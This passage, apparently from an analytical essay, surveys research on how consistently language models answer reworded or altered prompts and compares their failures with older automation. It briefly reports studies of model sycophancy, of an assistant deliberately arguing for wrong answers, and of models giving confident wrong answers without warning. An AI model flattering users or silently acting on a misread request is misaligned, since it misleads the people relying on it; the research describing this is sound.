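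The test also distinguishes models that score about the same on the usual measure. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, family pass@4 ranged only from 98.5 to 100 percent, while family pass^4 ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent. The best result came from one of the strongest models available, so more capable models do seem to be more consistent here.

None of these figures measures how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The failure also had to be shocking, meaning that it looked absurd next to the model's other abilities. A test built this way will contain failures however rare they are in daily use. The selection also makes model generations harder to compare. A newer model could do better partly because the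 researchers chose questions that earlier models got wrong, and it may fail on different ones.

The exam also measures more than sensitivity to meaning-preserving changes. A variant with different objects or a different layout can have a different correct answer, and family pass^4 combines the effect of the variants with chance variation between attempts. The exam results are therefore better evidence about whether a model can reliably do a simple kind of task than about whether a paraphrase makes it fail.

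Most of the failures also had little to do with wording, since 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Rojas reports that 31 percent of wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture, and 23 percent involved miscounting objects. The 228 text-only prompts make up 42 percent of the exam but can account for no more than 27 percent of its wrong answers. The leading models therefore fail less often on plain text than on the exam as a whole.

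### Errors planted in the reasoning

An agent often has to continue from work that contains a mistake, whether its own or another program's. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested whether larger models handle this better. The researchers gave 13 models school mathematics problems from GSM8K, each with the first steps of a correct solution, and asked them to finish it. They then repeated the test with a flaw in those steps, using 100 problems for each of five kinds of flaw.

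The table shows accuracy before and after for two of the flaws. In the first, an equation has the wrong result. In the second, the arithmetic is right but the unit has changed, for instance from minutes to seconds.

| Model | Wrong result (%) | Changed unit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 → 22 | 83 → 50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 → 39 | 85 → 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 61 | 87 → 80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 → 73 | 97 → 77 |
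| Mistral Large | 97 → 89 | 97 → 96 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 → 92 | 99 → 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 → 99 | 100 → 98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 → 98 | 99 → 96 |

When the given solution contains a wrong result, the two smallest models lose more than half of their accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lose none. In one problem, the planted error was 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28, without comment. In another, the given steps put Carmen's money at 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that this was a typo, corrected it to 33 and solved the problem. Such a comment is what the warning claim requires, because it tells the reader that an earlier step was wrong.

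Changed units hurt the weakest models less than wrong results did, but remained more of a problem for the strong ones. Aravindan and Kejriwal estimate that a tenfold increase in parameters raises the share of accuracy a model keeps by 0.19 for wrong results and by 0.065 for changed units. Both estimates are rough because the researchers had to guess the sizes of the commercial models. They also caution that some questions, such as "How long will it take?", don't specify a unit, so the grader may reject a reasonable answer given in seconds.

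The other three flaws did little damage on average. Skipped steps lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, a false claim attributed to the problem's author by 2.8, and irrelevant remarks by 0.4. The drop from irrelevant remarks may be small only because the test was too easy. In the paper's example, which asks for Rachel's age, the padded solution already contains the answer, 19, and a model only has to copy it.

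A wrong equation is hardly a trivial change, and a person who trusts a half-finished solution might copy the mistake too, so the experiment is weak evidence about premise 3 of the argument against graceful degradation. But it shows that one kind of fragility can almost disappear with scale while a similar kind, in the same problems, shrinks slowly.

### Tests without a right answer

Whether capability helps is less clear when a test measures a model's conduct. In mid-2026, a small team spent five days checking whether rewording prompts changes how 14 models behave in tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The team wrote 26 variations of each prompt, with changes ranging from typing errors to a different tone. It found no clear link between a model's general capability and its sensitivity to rewording, with one exception. Presenting a request as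 hypothetical made the less capable models more sycophantic than the capable ones, largely because of a few Llama models. The project used only seven original prompts, and the results were so noisy that the team could easily have missed a real link.

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues found that on tasks with a right answer, higher average performance goes with lower variance across 132,000 prompt variants. They call this a scaling law, but some of it is arithmetic. If a model gets a share *a* of its answers right, the variance of its marks cannot exceed *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 at 50 percent accuracy and 0.0475 at 95 percent. Users still benefit, because fewer answers go wrong after a harmless change of wording. Xie and colleagues also link stable results to prompts that use the subject's technical terms and state explicitly what to do, which is easy to try.

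### What longer reasoning can repair

Reasoning gives a model a chance to catch its own misreadings. Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable agents than comparable non-reasoning models, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy. In Humanity's First Exam, extra reasoning helped on text and symbolic tasks but far less on visual ones. Longer reasoning may not help much if the model misread the details of the image at the start.

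Written reasoning is also of limited help with altered text. In Brittlebench, it barely reduced Claude Opus 4.5's loss, and in other tests some models became more distracted by irrelevant details the longer they reasoned. Users pay for the extra tokens and wait for them on every request, including the large majority that the model would have answered correctly anyway.

### Training on several versions

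A developer can do the extra work once, during training, by showing a model each question in several forms. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three paraphrases of each. They considered a question solved in one format if the model got at least two of the three paraphrases right. They then counted how many questions the model solved in at least one format and how many it solved in all four.

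| Model and training | Training data | Solved in at least one format (%) | Solved in all four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B, no extra training | – | 76.7 | 12.1 |
| GLM4-9B, multiple choice only | 1.9× | 81.6 | 12.1 |
| GLM4-9B, 30% of questions in all formats | 1.9× | 90.2 | 17.8 |
| GLM4-9B, every question in all formats | 4× | 92.2 | 19.6 |
| GLM4-32B, no extra training | – | 89.9 | 26.0 |
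| GLM4-32B, every question in all formats | 4× | 93.3 | 31.1 |

The amount of training data is relative to using each question in multiple-choice form only. In the second row, which is the control, nearly twice as much multiple-choice training made the model better at multiple choice but did not change its consistency, so the gain in consistency must have come from the variety of formats. Rewriting just the 30 percent of questions on which the untrained model was least consistent produced most of that gain. But the larger model was more consistent before any extra training than the smaller one was after it, so although size and training both help, size helped more on this test.

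Even the trained GLM4-32B was still very inconsistent, since it solved only a third of the questions in every format, counting just those it solved in at least one. Part of this inconsistency comes from the test. Random guessing gets half of the true-or-false versions right, so the questions solved in at least one format include many that the model can't really answer. Recalling an answer is also harder than recognizing it in a list, for people as well as for models, so changing the format isn't trivial in the way that paraphrasing is. And a human check found that only about 92 percent of the rewrites kept the original answer.

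A more troubling limit is that the training carried over little to other tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, the fully trained GLM4-9B improved from 23.4 to 24.6 percent on open questions and by less than a point on multiple choice.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) mainly tested this kind of transfer in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They trained four open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, using many differently worded templates, then tested them on 11 datasets from tasks not included in training. Their score measures how much of the expected answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's reply, with 1 as a perfect match.

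The simplest method did about as well as any. It uses many templates but only one in each batch, the group of examples that determines a single update to the network. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.363 under the worst template when trained this way, compared with 0.210 when trained with one template per dataset. Putting every template of a question into the same batch worked less well. The researchers computed the update that each template would have caused on its own, and found that these updates would have changed 57 to 64 percent of the network's parameters in conflicting directions, so they partly cancelled out when combined.

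Two other methods, both more elaborate, train directly against the sensitivity. One adds a penalty when two versions of a prompt lead to different output probabilities. The other trains the network to represent prompts more similarly when they have the same meaning and less similarly when they don't. Both largely had these effects on material like the training data, but neither reliably beat the simple method on new tasks. The second, for example, grouped prompts well when they came with their answers but barely grouped them when they came alone, as users' prompts do.

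With every method Sadrieh and Štefánik tried, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40 to 57 percent of performance. That figure needs some caution, because a gap between extremes is always larger than a typical difference, and scoring by matching words also marks down correct answers in an unexpected form. The four models are also small. On Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest Llama model they tested, several methods lowered the worst score. The pattern resembles KataGo's, where training against known attacks defeated those attacks but gave much less protection against new ones.

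### Correcting and averaging the answers

Another approach is to process the model's answers without changing the model. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several such methods with additional training across eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters and 52 tasks with fixed answer options. The study changed only the layout of the prompts, such as capital letters, spaces, and whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers. It measured sensitivity as the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of ten layouts.

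Batch calibration was the most effective method and needed the least extra computing, almost none. It estimates the model's average bias towards each option across a batch of questions, then subtracts that bias from every answer. For example, if a certain layout makes a model answer "yes" too readily, batch calibration corrects for this. The method raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly reduced the spread for six of them.

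Batch calibration works only when the options are known in advance and the software can read their probabilities. It also assumes that the right answers are roughly balanced. If 90 percent of the right answers are "yes", the method wrongly treats the high share of "yes" answers as model bias and corrects for it. When Seleznyov and colleagues built such a test, batch calibration dropped from slightly better than ordinary prompting to worse.

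Additional training on varied layouts, which adjusted only a small number of added weights, had almost the opposite effect. It gave the highest accuracy in the comparison but significantly reduced the spread in only one of the eight models, so accuracy and steadiness can evidently improve separately.

Some of the measured sensitivity again came from how the researchers scored the answers. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy had an average standard deviation of 16 points across layouts when a program compared its written answers with the exact expected text, but only 1.5 points when the program took the most probable of the listed options. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, by contrast, scoring by probability was the less stable method. The two results are compatible if the instability comes from graders that can't recognize a right answer in an unexpected form, since exact matching is as rigid as looking up the probability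 of a single letter.

The most general remedy is to ask the same question in several versions and combine the answers. Averaging the probabilities over several layouts significantly reduced the spread for four of the eight models, but it lowered accuracy because one bad layout could distort the average. A majority vote is less affected by this. Seleznyov and colleagues tried it on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, much stronger models that still had spreads of up to 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Voting reduced the spread in 19 of 20 cases, by at least 44 percent in nine of them.

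Voting across several wordings of a question strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model chooses the right one in 80 percent of wordings. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over five wordings will be right 94 percent of the time. If the model is right in only 40 percent of wordings, the majority will be right 32 percent of the time. Voting should therefore remove many of the scattered flips that near ties cause, though it takes five requests instead of one, and it should make consistent mistakes more consistent. Five paraphrases of the kiwi problem would all still mention the five small kiwis, so a model that subtracts them every time would still be wrong after voting.

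Disagreement among the votes can also warn of a failure. If four wordings of a request lead an assistant to cancel a subscription and a fifth leads it to pause it, the software can ask the customer before doing either. This can't catch failures that occur under every wording.

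## Are these the hidden edges of older automation in new places?

A driverless shuttle was behind a tractor-trailer that slowly reversed to make room to manoeuvre. The truck driver expected the shuttle to reverse too, as a human driver would have done. The shuttle had no rule for this situation and could not drive backwards, so the two collided. Missy Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, describes the crash as a case of automation meeting a situation its designers had not prepared it for.

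Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, describe a different kind of failure. A language model that can add 50-digit numbers gets "Add 3913 and 92" wrong. It may get the sum right if the user types "3913 + 92 =" or asks again. Small sums are well within the model's ability, so unlike the shuttle, it has not reached its limit.

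### Failures inside the working range

Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models from three families on sums, anagrams, geography, science and text editing, with 15 natural wordings for each kind of task. They rated each question's difficulty as the percentage of ordinary people they would expect to fail it. The models generally got fewer questions right as difficulty rose, so people's sense of difficulty is a fair guide to where a model will do well. But some errors remained on the easiest questions in almost every case. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions.

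The paper's easiest questions aren't all easy. The easiest geography question it prints as an example asks for the largest city within 27 kilometres of Toronto, and the researchers estimate that 92 percent of people would fail it. Three-letter anagrams are a fairer example of an easy task. The models also date from 2020 to 2023, and the study left out reasoning models and models that use tools. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others. Hand-picked examples can't show how often a model fails, but Humanity's First Exam found that the leading models of late 2026 still get some very easy questions wrong.

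Zhou and colleagues found that the difficulty of a question made little difference to how sensitive models were to its wording, and Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic link between the two in agents. These findings count against the idea that such failures mark the limits of a model's competence, because rewording should then do the most damage on hard questions.

Cummings attributes brittleness to a difference in how people and machines handle missing information. A driver who sees a lane marking half covered by snow works out where the rest must be. Cummings calls this top-down reasoning and argues that machine learning lacks it, because image networks build up from small patterns such as edges. On this account, a network should do well at keeping a car in a clearly marked lane and badly where uncertainty is high, for instance when leaves cover part of a stop sign. Engineers often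 respond to such failures by collecting more examples of them, but Cummings doubts that they can collect enough.

Her account fits the shuttle better than it fits language models. GPT-4 restored sentences with scrambled letters by using the surrounding words, which is clearly filling gaps from expectation. "End my plan" involves little uncertainty, so it should be an easy case. Her example of software that understands a New Yorker but not someone from Appalachia saying the same sentence is closer to the failures at issue here, since only the form of the input differs.

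Woods argues more generally that every system has finite resources and the world keeps changing, so surprises at the boundary are certain, whatever the technology. In his lecture abstract, he cites the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the collapse of the Texas power supply in 2021. He also holds that operators hide brittleness by filling the gaps. If so, an assistant may have a good record partly because clerks quietly correct it, and the record would get worse if the company dismissed them.

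Woods's argument probably applies to general models too. But it concerns events that challenge a system's limits, and a reworded request like "end my plan" isn't such an event. Failures on reworded requests are therefore weak evidence for Woods's position, even if it is right.

### Silent failures

Older automation also failed without warning. In the 1980s, highly automated flight decks sometimes surprised pilots who had lost track of what the automation was doing. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarizes a recent re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Changes in the automation's settings could be hidden from the crew, cues could be ambiguous, and the automation sometimes handed control back to the pilots late and abruptly.

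Woods compares such systems to the literal-minded machines that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about in 1950. A literal-minded machine does the right thing for the situation its software represents, even when the actual situation is different. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) argues that the risk grows as systems become more autonomous.

An assistant that misreads "end my plan" as a request to pause a subscription would fail in this way. It would carry out the pause perfectly and, if prompted to rate its confidence, might well give a high rating because it had done what it took the request to mean. A rating is more likely to help when the model was nearly undecided between pausing and cancelling.

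Rabanser and colleagues found that on GAIA, newer agents' confidence ratings separated failures from successes no better than older agents' ratings did, which makes the ratings less useful to a supervisor. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 requests and gets 30 wrong, and a clerk has time to check the 100 with the lowest ratings. The clerk will find about three of the errors if the ratings are unrelated to which requests failed, and all 30 if the ratings separate failures from successes perfectly. The agents also gave their ratings after finishing each task, which is too late to stop a payment that nobody can reverse.

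A model can also warn users by declining to answer. Zhou and colleagues found that non-answers became rarer from the earliest GPT models to GPT-4, and that plausible wrong answers largely replaced them. Most of the early models' non-answers were text that nobody could interpret as an answer, which made the failure obvious but wasn't a sign of caution. In most cases, models did not decline much more often as questions got harder.

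Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses a bridge to explain why warnings are so valuable. Half of its spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, and the long ones are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but 80 percent of the walking distance is on long spans, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who needs this second average to be below 6 metres should stay off the bridge, but one who can also see which spans are short can use part of it. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but 80 percent of the distance is still on the longer ones.

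The supports stand for tasks that an AI system has mastered, and the spans stand for the gaps between them. Gans's model is theoretical, and it explains gaps in a system's competence better than it explains answer flips. In his equations, reliability changes gradually from one task to the next, so a system should be about equally reliable on two similar requests.

### Repeated failures and shared failures

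Conventional software usually does the same thing given the same input and state. An engineer who knows which input caused a failure can reproduce it, fix the fault and check the repair. A language model may fail once and then succeed four times on the same prompt, even at temperature zero. This makes failures harder to diagnose and makes a single success weaker evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

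Copies of a model have the same weights, but whether they fail on the same requests, as copies of a faulty program do, depends on why the model fails. Suppose 1,000 offices send the same reworded request to the same assistant, which fails on 5 percent of requests. If the failures are random, about 50 offices will get a wrong result, and running the request on a second copy will usually expose the mistake. If the assistant always fails on 5 percent of wordings and this is one of them, all 1,000 offices will get a wrong result, and a second copy will repeat the mistake.

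The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but only the shared failures resemble a design fault in older automation. If models subtracted the small kiwis every time, that would be a shared failure. KataGo's vulnerability to the ring attack is one, because other Go programs have it too. Near ties between possible answers produce chance failures, at least when the software draws its answers at random.

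### When asking again helps

A user can fix a chance failure with almost no effort by asking again, while passengers in a car that has failed to see an obstacle cannot try again. This difference is one of the best reasons to treat the two kinds of failure separately, but it holds only if the user notices that the first answer was wrong.

Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct. Easy sums and a wider range of anagrams were the only questions on which people rarely accepted wrong answers. Both are simple to check. For an anagram, anyone can compare its letters with those of the proposed word. On the other tasks, people often approved wrong answers, even to questions they could recognize as hard.

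Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn from experience which advice to ignore. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong one with others. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation later followed the helpful assistant 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Participants without that feedback followed the helpful assistant 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

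These questions were hard to check: a separate group of students got only 47 percent right with two options to choose from. The researchers had also instructed the assistant to argue for the wrong answer, so it may have been more persuasive than a model that is unintentionally wrong. A clerk who can look up whether a subscription is still active can catch errors much more easily. Still, an assistant that is always wrong should be the easiest kind to detect, much easier than one that is wrong on a few scattered requests.

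Recovery also matters less when a person approves each action before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent failing unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

### Unreliability or brittleness?

On this view, a model whose errors are rare, scattered and easy to correct is unreliable in the ordinary way, like a clerk who misreads one message in a hundred. Nobody would call that clerk brittle. The word "edge" is misleading for such errors because there is no boundary at which performance collapses.

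Whether a failure is an ordinary error or a sign that the system has reached its limits matters because the remedies differ. Repetition, voting and spot checks reduce ordinary errors but do little for a system that has reached its limits. To manage those limits, operators need to know where they are, keep the system inside them and be ready to take over.

Trying similar wordings can help to tell an edge from a near tie. An edge separates a region where a system works from one where it doesn't, so if a reworded request has crossed an edge, similar wordings should fail too. If most of them succeed, the failure was probably a near tie. The small average losses from careful paraphrase suggest that near ties are more common for strong models. However, shortcuts in the training data do create regions of failure with something like an edge around them, and these regions can lie among tasks people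 consider easy.

A weakness in the defence of general models is that scattered failures can be harder to plan around than failures with a known boundary, even when they do less harm on average. Drivers can learn not to rely on lane-keeping in snow, but users of a general model cannot learn to avoid the ordinary phrases that make it fail if they do not know which ones they are.

### What people conclude from a silly mistake

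Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) studied how people react when an automated aid fails at something easy. Participants looked for targets with an aid that sometimes missed them. When the aid made errors on easy trials, participants trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, and they did worse overall than people whose aid failed only on difficult ones. The researchers recommended telling operators specifically what an aid can't do. That is good advice for a sensor with a known range, but a developer can't list the phrases a language model will misread.

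*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on generative AI with 577 people. Participants watched a tool draw ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. They then bid money to use the tool, knowing that a correct diagram would earn them 50 cents. Bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

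The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of about five cents, so it may have missed a smaller penalty for silly mistakes. Participants also saw the diagrams roughly in order of complexity, with all the failures at one end, so they could work out where the tool was weak. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept strange weaknesses if they follow a clear pattern, as people accept that a calculator is excellent at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. When failures are scattered across different wordings, users have no such pattern to learn.

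A field experiment did find a penalty for bizarre errors, and its errors were closer to misread requests. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) showed parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Each mistake answered a different question from the one asked, and all were equally useless. Some were understandable, as if a parent had asked about car seat brands and been told where to install the seat. Others were bizarre, as if the chatbot had recommended baby food instead. Afterwards, 49 percent of those who saw understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39 percent of those who saw bizarre ones. Only about 15 people in the first group and 6 in the second then used the chatbot, so the evidence on actual use is thin.

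Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people judge AI by what would be easy or reasonable for a human. Consistent with this, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, a 2025 experiment, found that people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to typical human choices than to the model's own. A bizarre mistake by a person would suggest general incompetence, but that inference was wrong for the chatbot, since parents rated most of its answers as very useful.

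Successes can mislead people too. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 cases in which someone estimated a model's chance of answering a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. In one example, Llama 2 70B correctly worked out which position Claire was playing after some players on a football team swapped positions. People who saw this became more confident that it would correctly answer a nearly identical question about Alice, but it got that one wrong.

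Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict such revisions, then compared the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. They conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are serious, because people trust them with the wrong questions. GPT-4 had the lowest score at the strictest setting, for a user who wants to be 99 percent sure, but the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The score at that setting depends almost entirely on how doubtful people are about the questions a model gets wrong, and GPT-4's fewer errors barely raise it. Judging from the scores, people would be roughly 60 percent confident on those questions, whichever model they were using. The study is therefore weak evidence that stronger models are more misleading, and better evidence that people can't foresee any model's failures from a single answer.

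### A clerk and twenty requests

Suppose a clerk tests an assistant on twenty standard requests, such as "Cancel my subscription" and "Change my delivery address", before letting it act alone. It handles all twenty correctly. The next day a customer writes "End my plan", and the assistant pauses the subscription instead of cancelling it.

The check showed that the assistant can cancel a subscription. It also put a rough limit on the failure rate. If the twenty requests were a random sample of standard requests, the clerk can be 95 percent confident that the assistant fails on fewer than about 14 percent. An assistant with a higher failure rate would pass all twenty less than 5 percent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). But an assistant that fails on one request in twenty would still pass the whole check 36 percent of the time.

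The check tested only standard wording. The clerk assumed the model would handle other wordings too, as a colleague would, since anyone who can cancel a subscription also knows what "end my plan" means. That assumption is usually right for a strong model, but the clerk can't tell from twenty successes with standard wording how often it is wrong.

The same twenty tests would have established more about an old menu-driven program. Each result would have held until someone changed the software, and the program would have rejected "End my plan" with an error message. It would have done the same with nearly everything else customers write in their own words, which is why the company wanted the assistant.

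The clerk could find out what kind of failure this was by sending "End my plan" several more times on a test account, then trying "Stop my plan" and "I don't want this plan any more". If the assistant usually cancels, the first result was probably a near tie between cancelling and pausing. If it pauses the subscription whenever a message contains the word "plan", the failure is systematic, and asking again won't help.

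For the next check, the clerk should draw messages at random from the company's inbox instead of writing them. The limit of 14 percent would then apply to the wordings customers use. To lower it to 1 percent, the assistant would have to handle 299 messages without a mistake. An easier safeguard is for the software to ask "Do you want to pause your subscription?" before it acts. This would add one message to the exchange, but the customer could correct the misreading whatever its cause.
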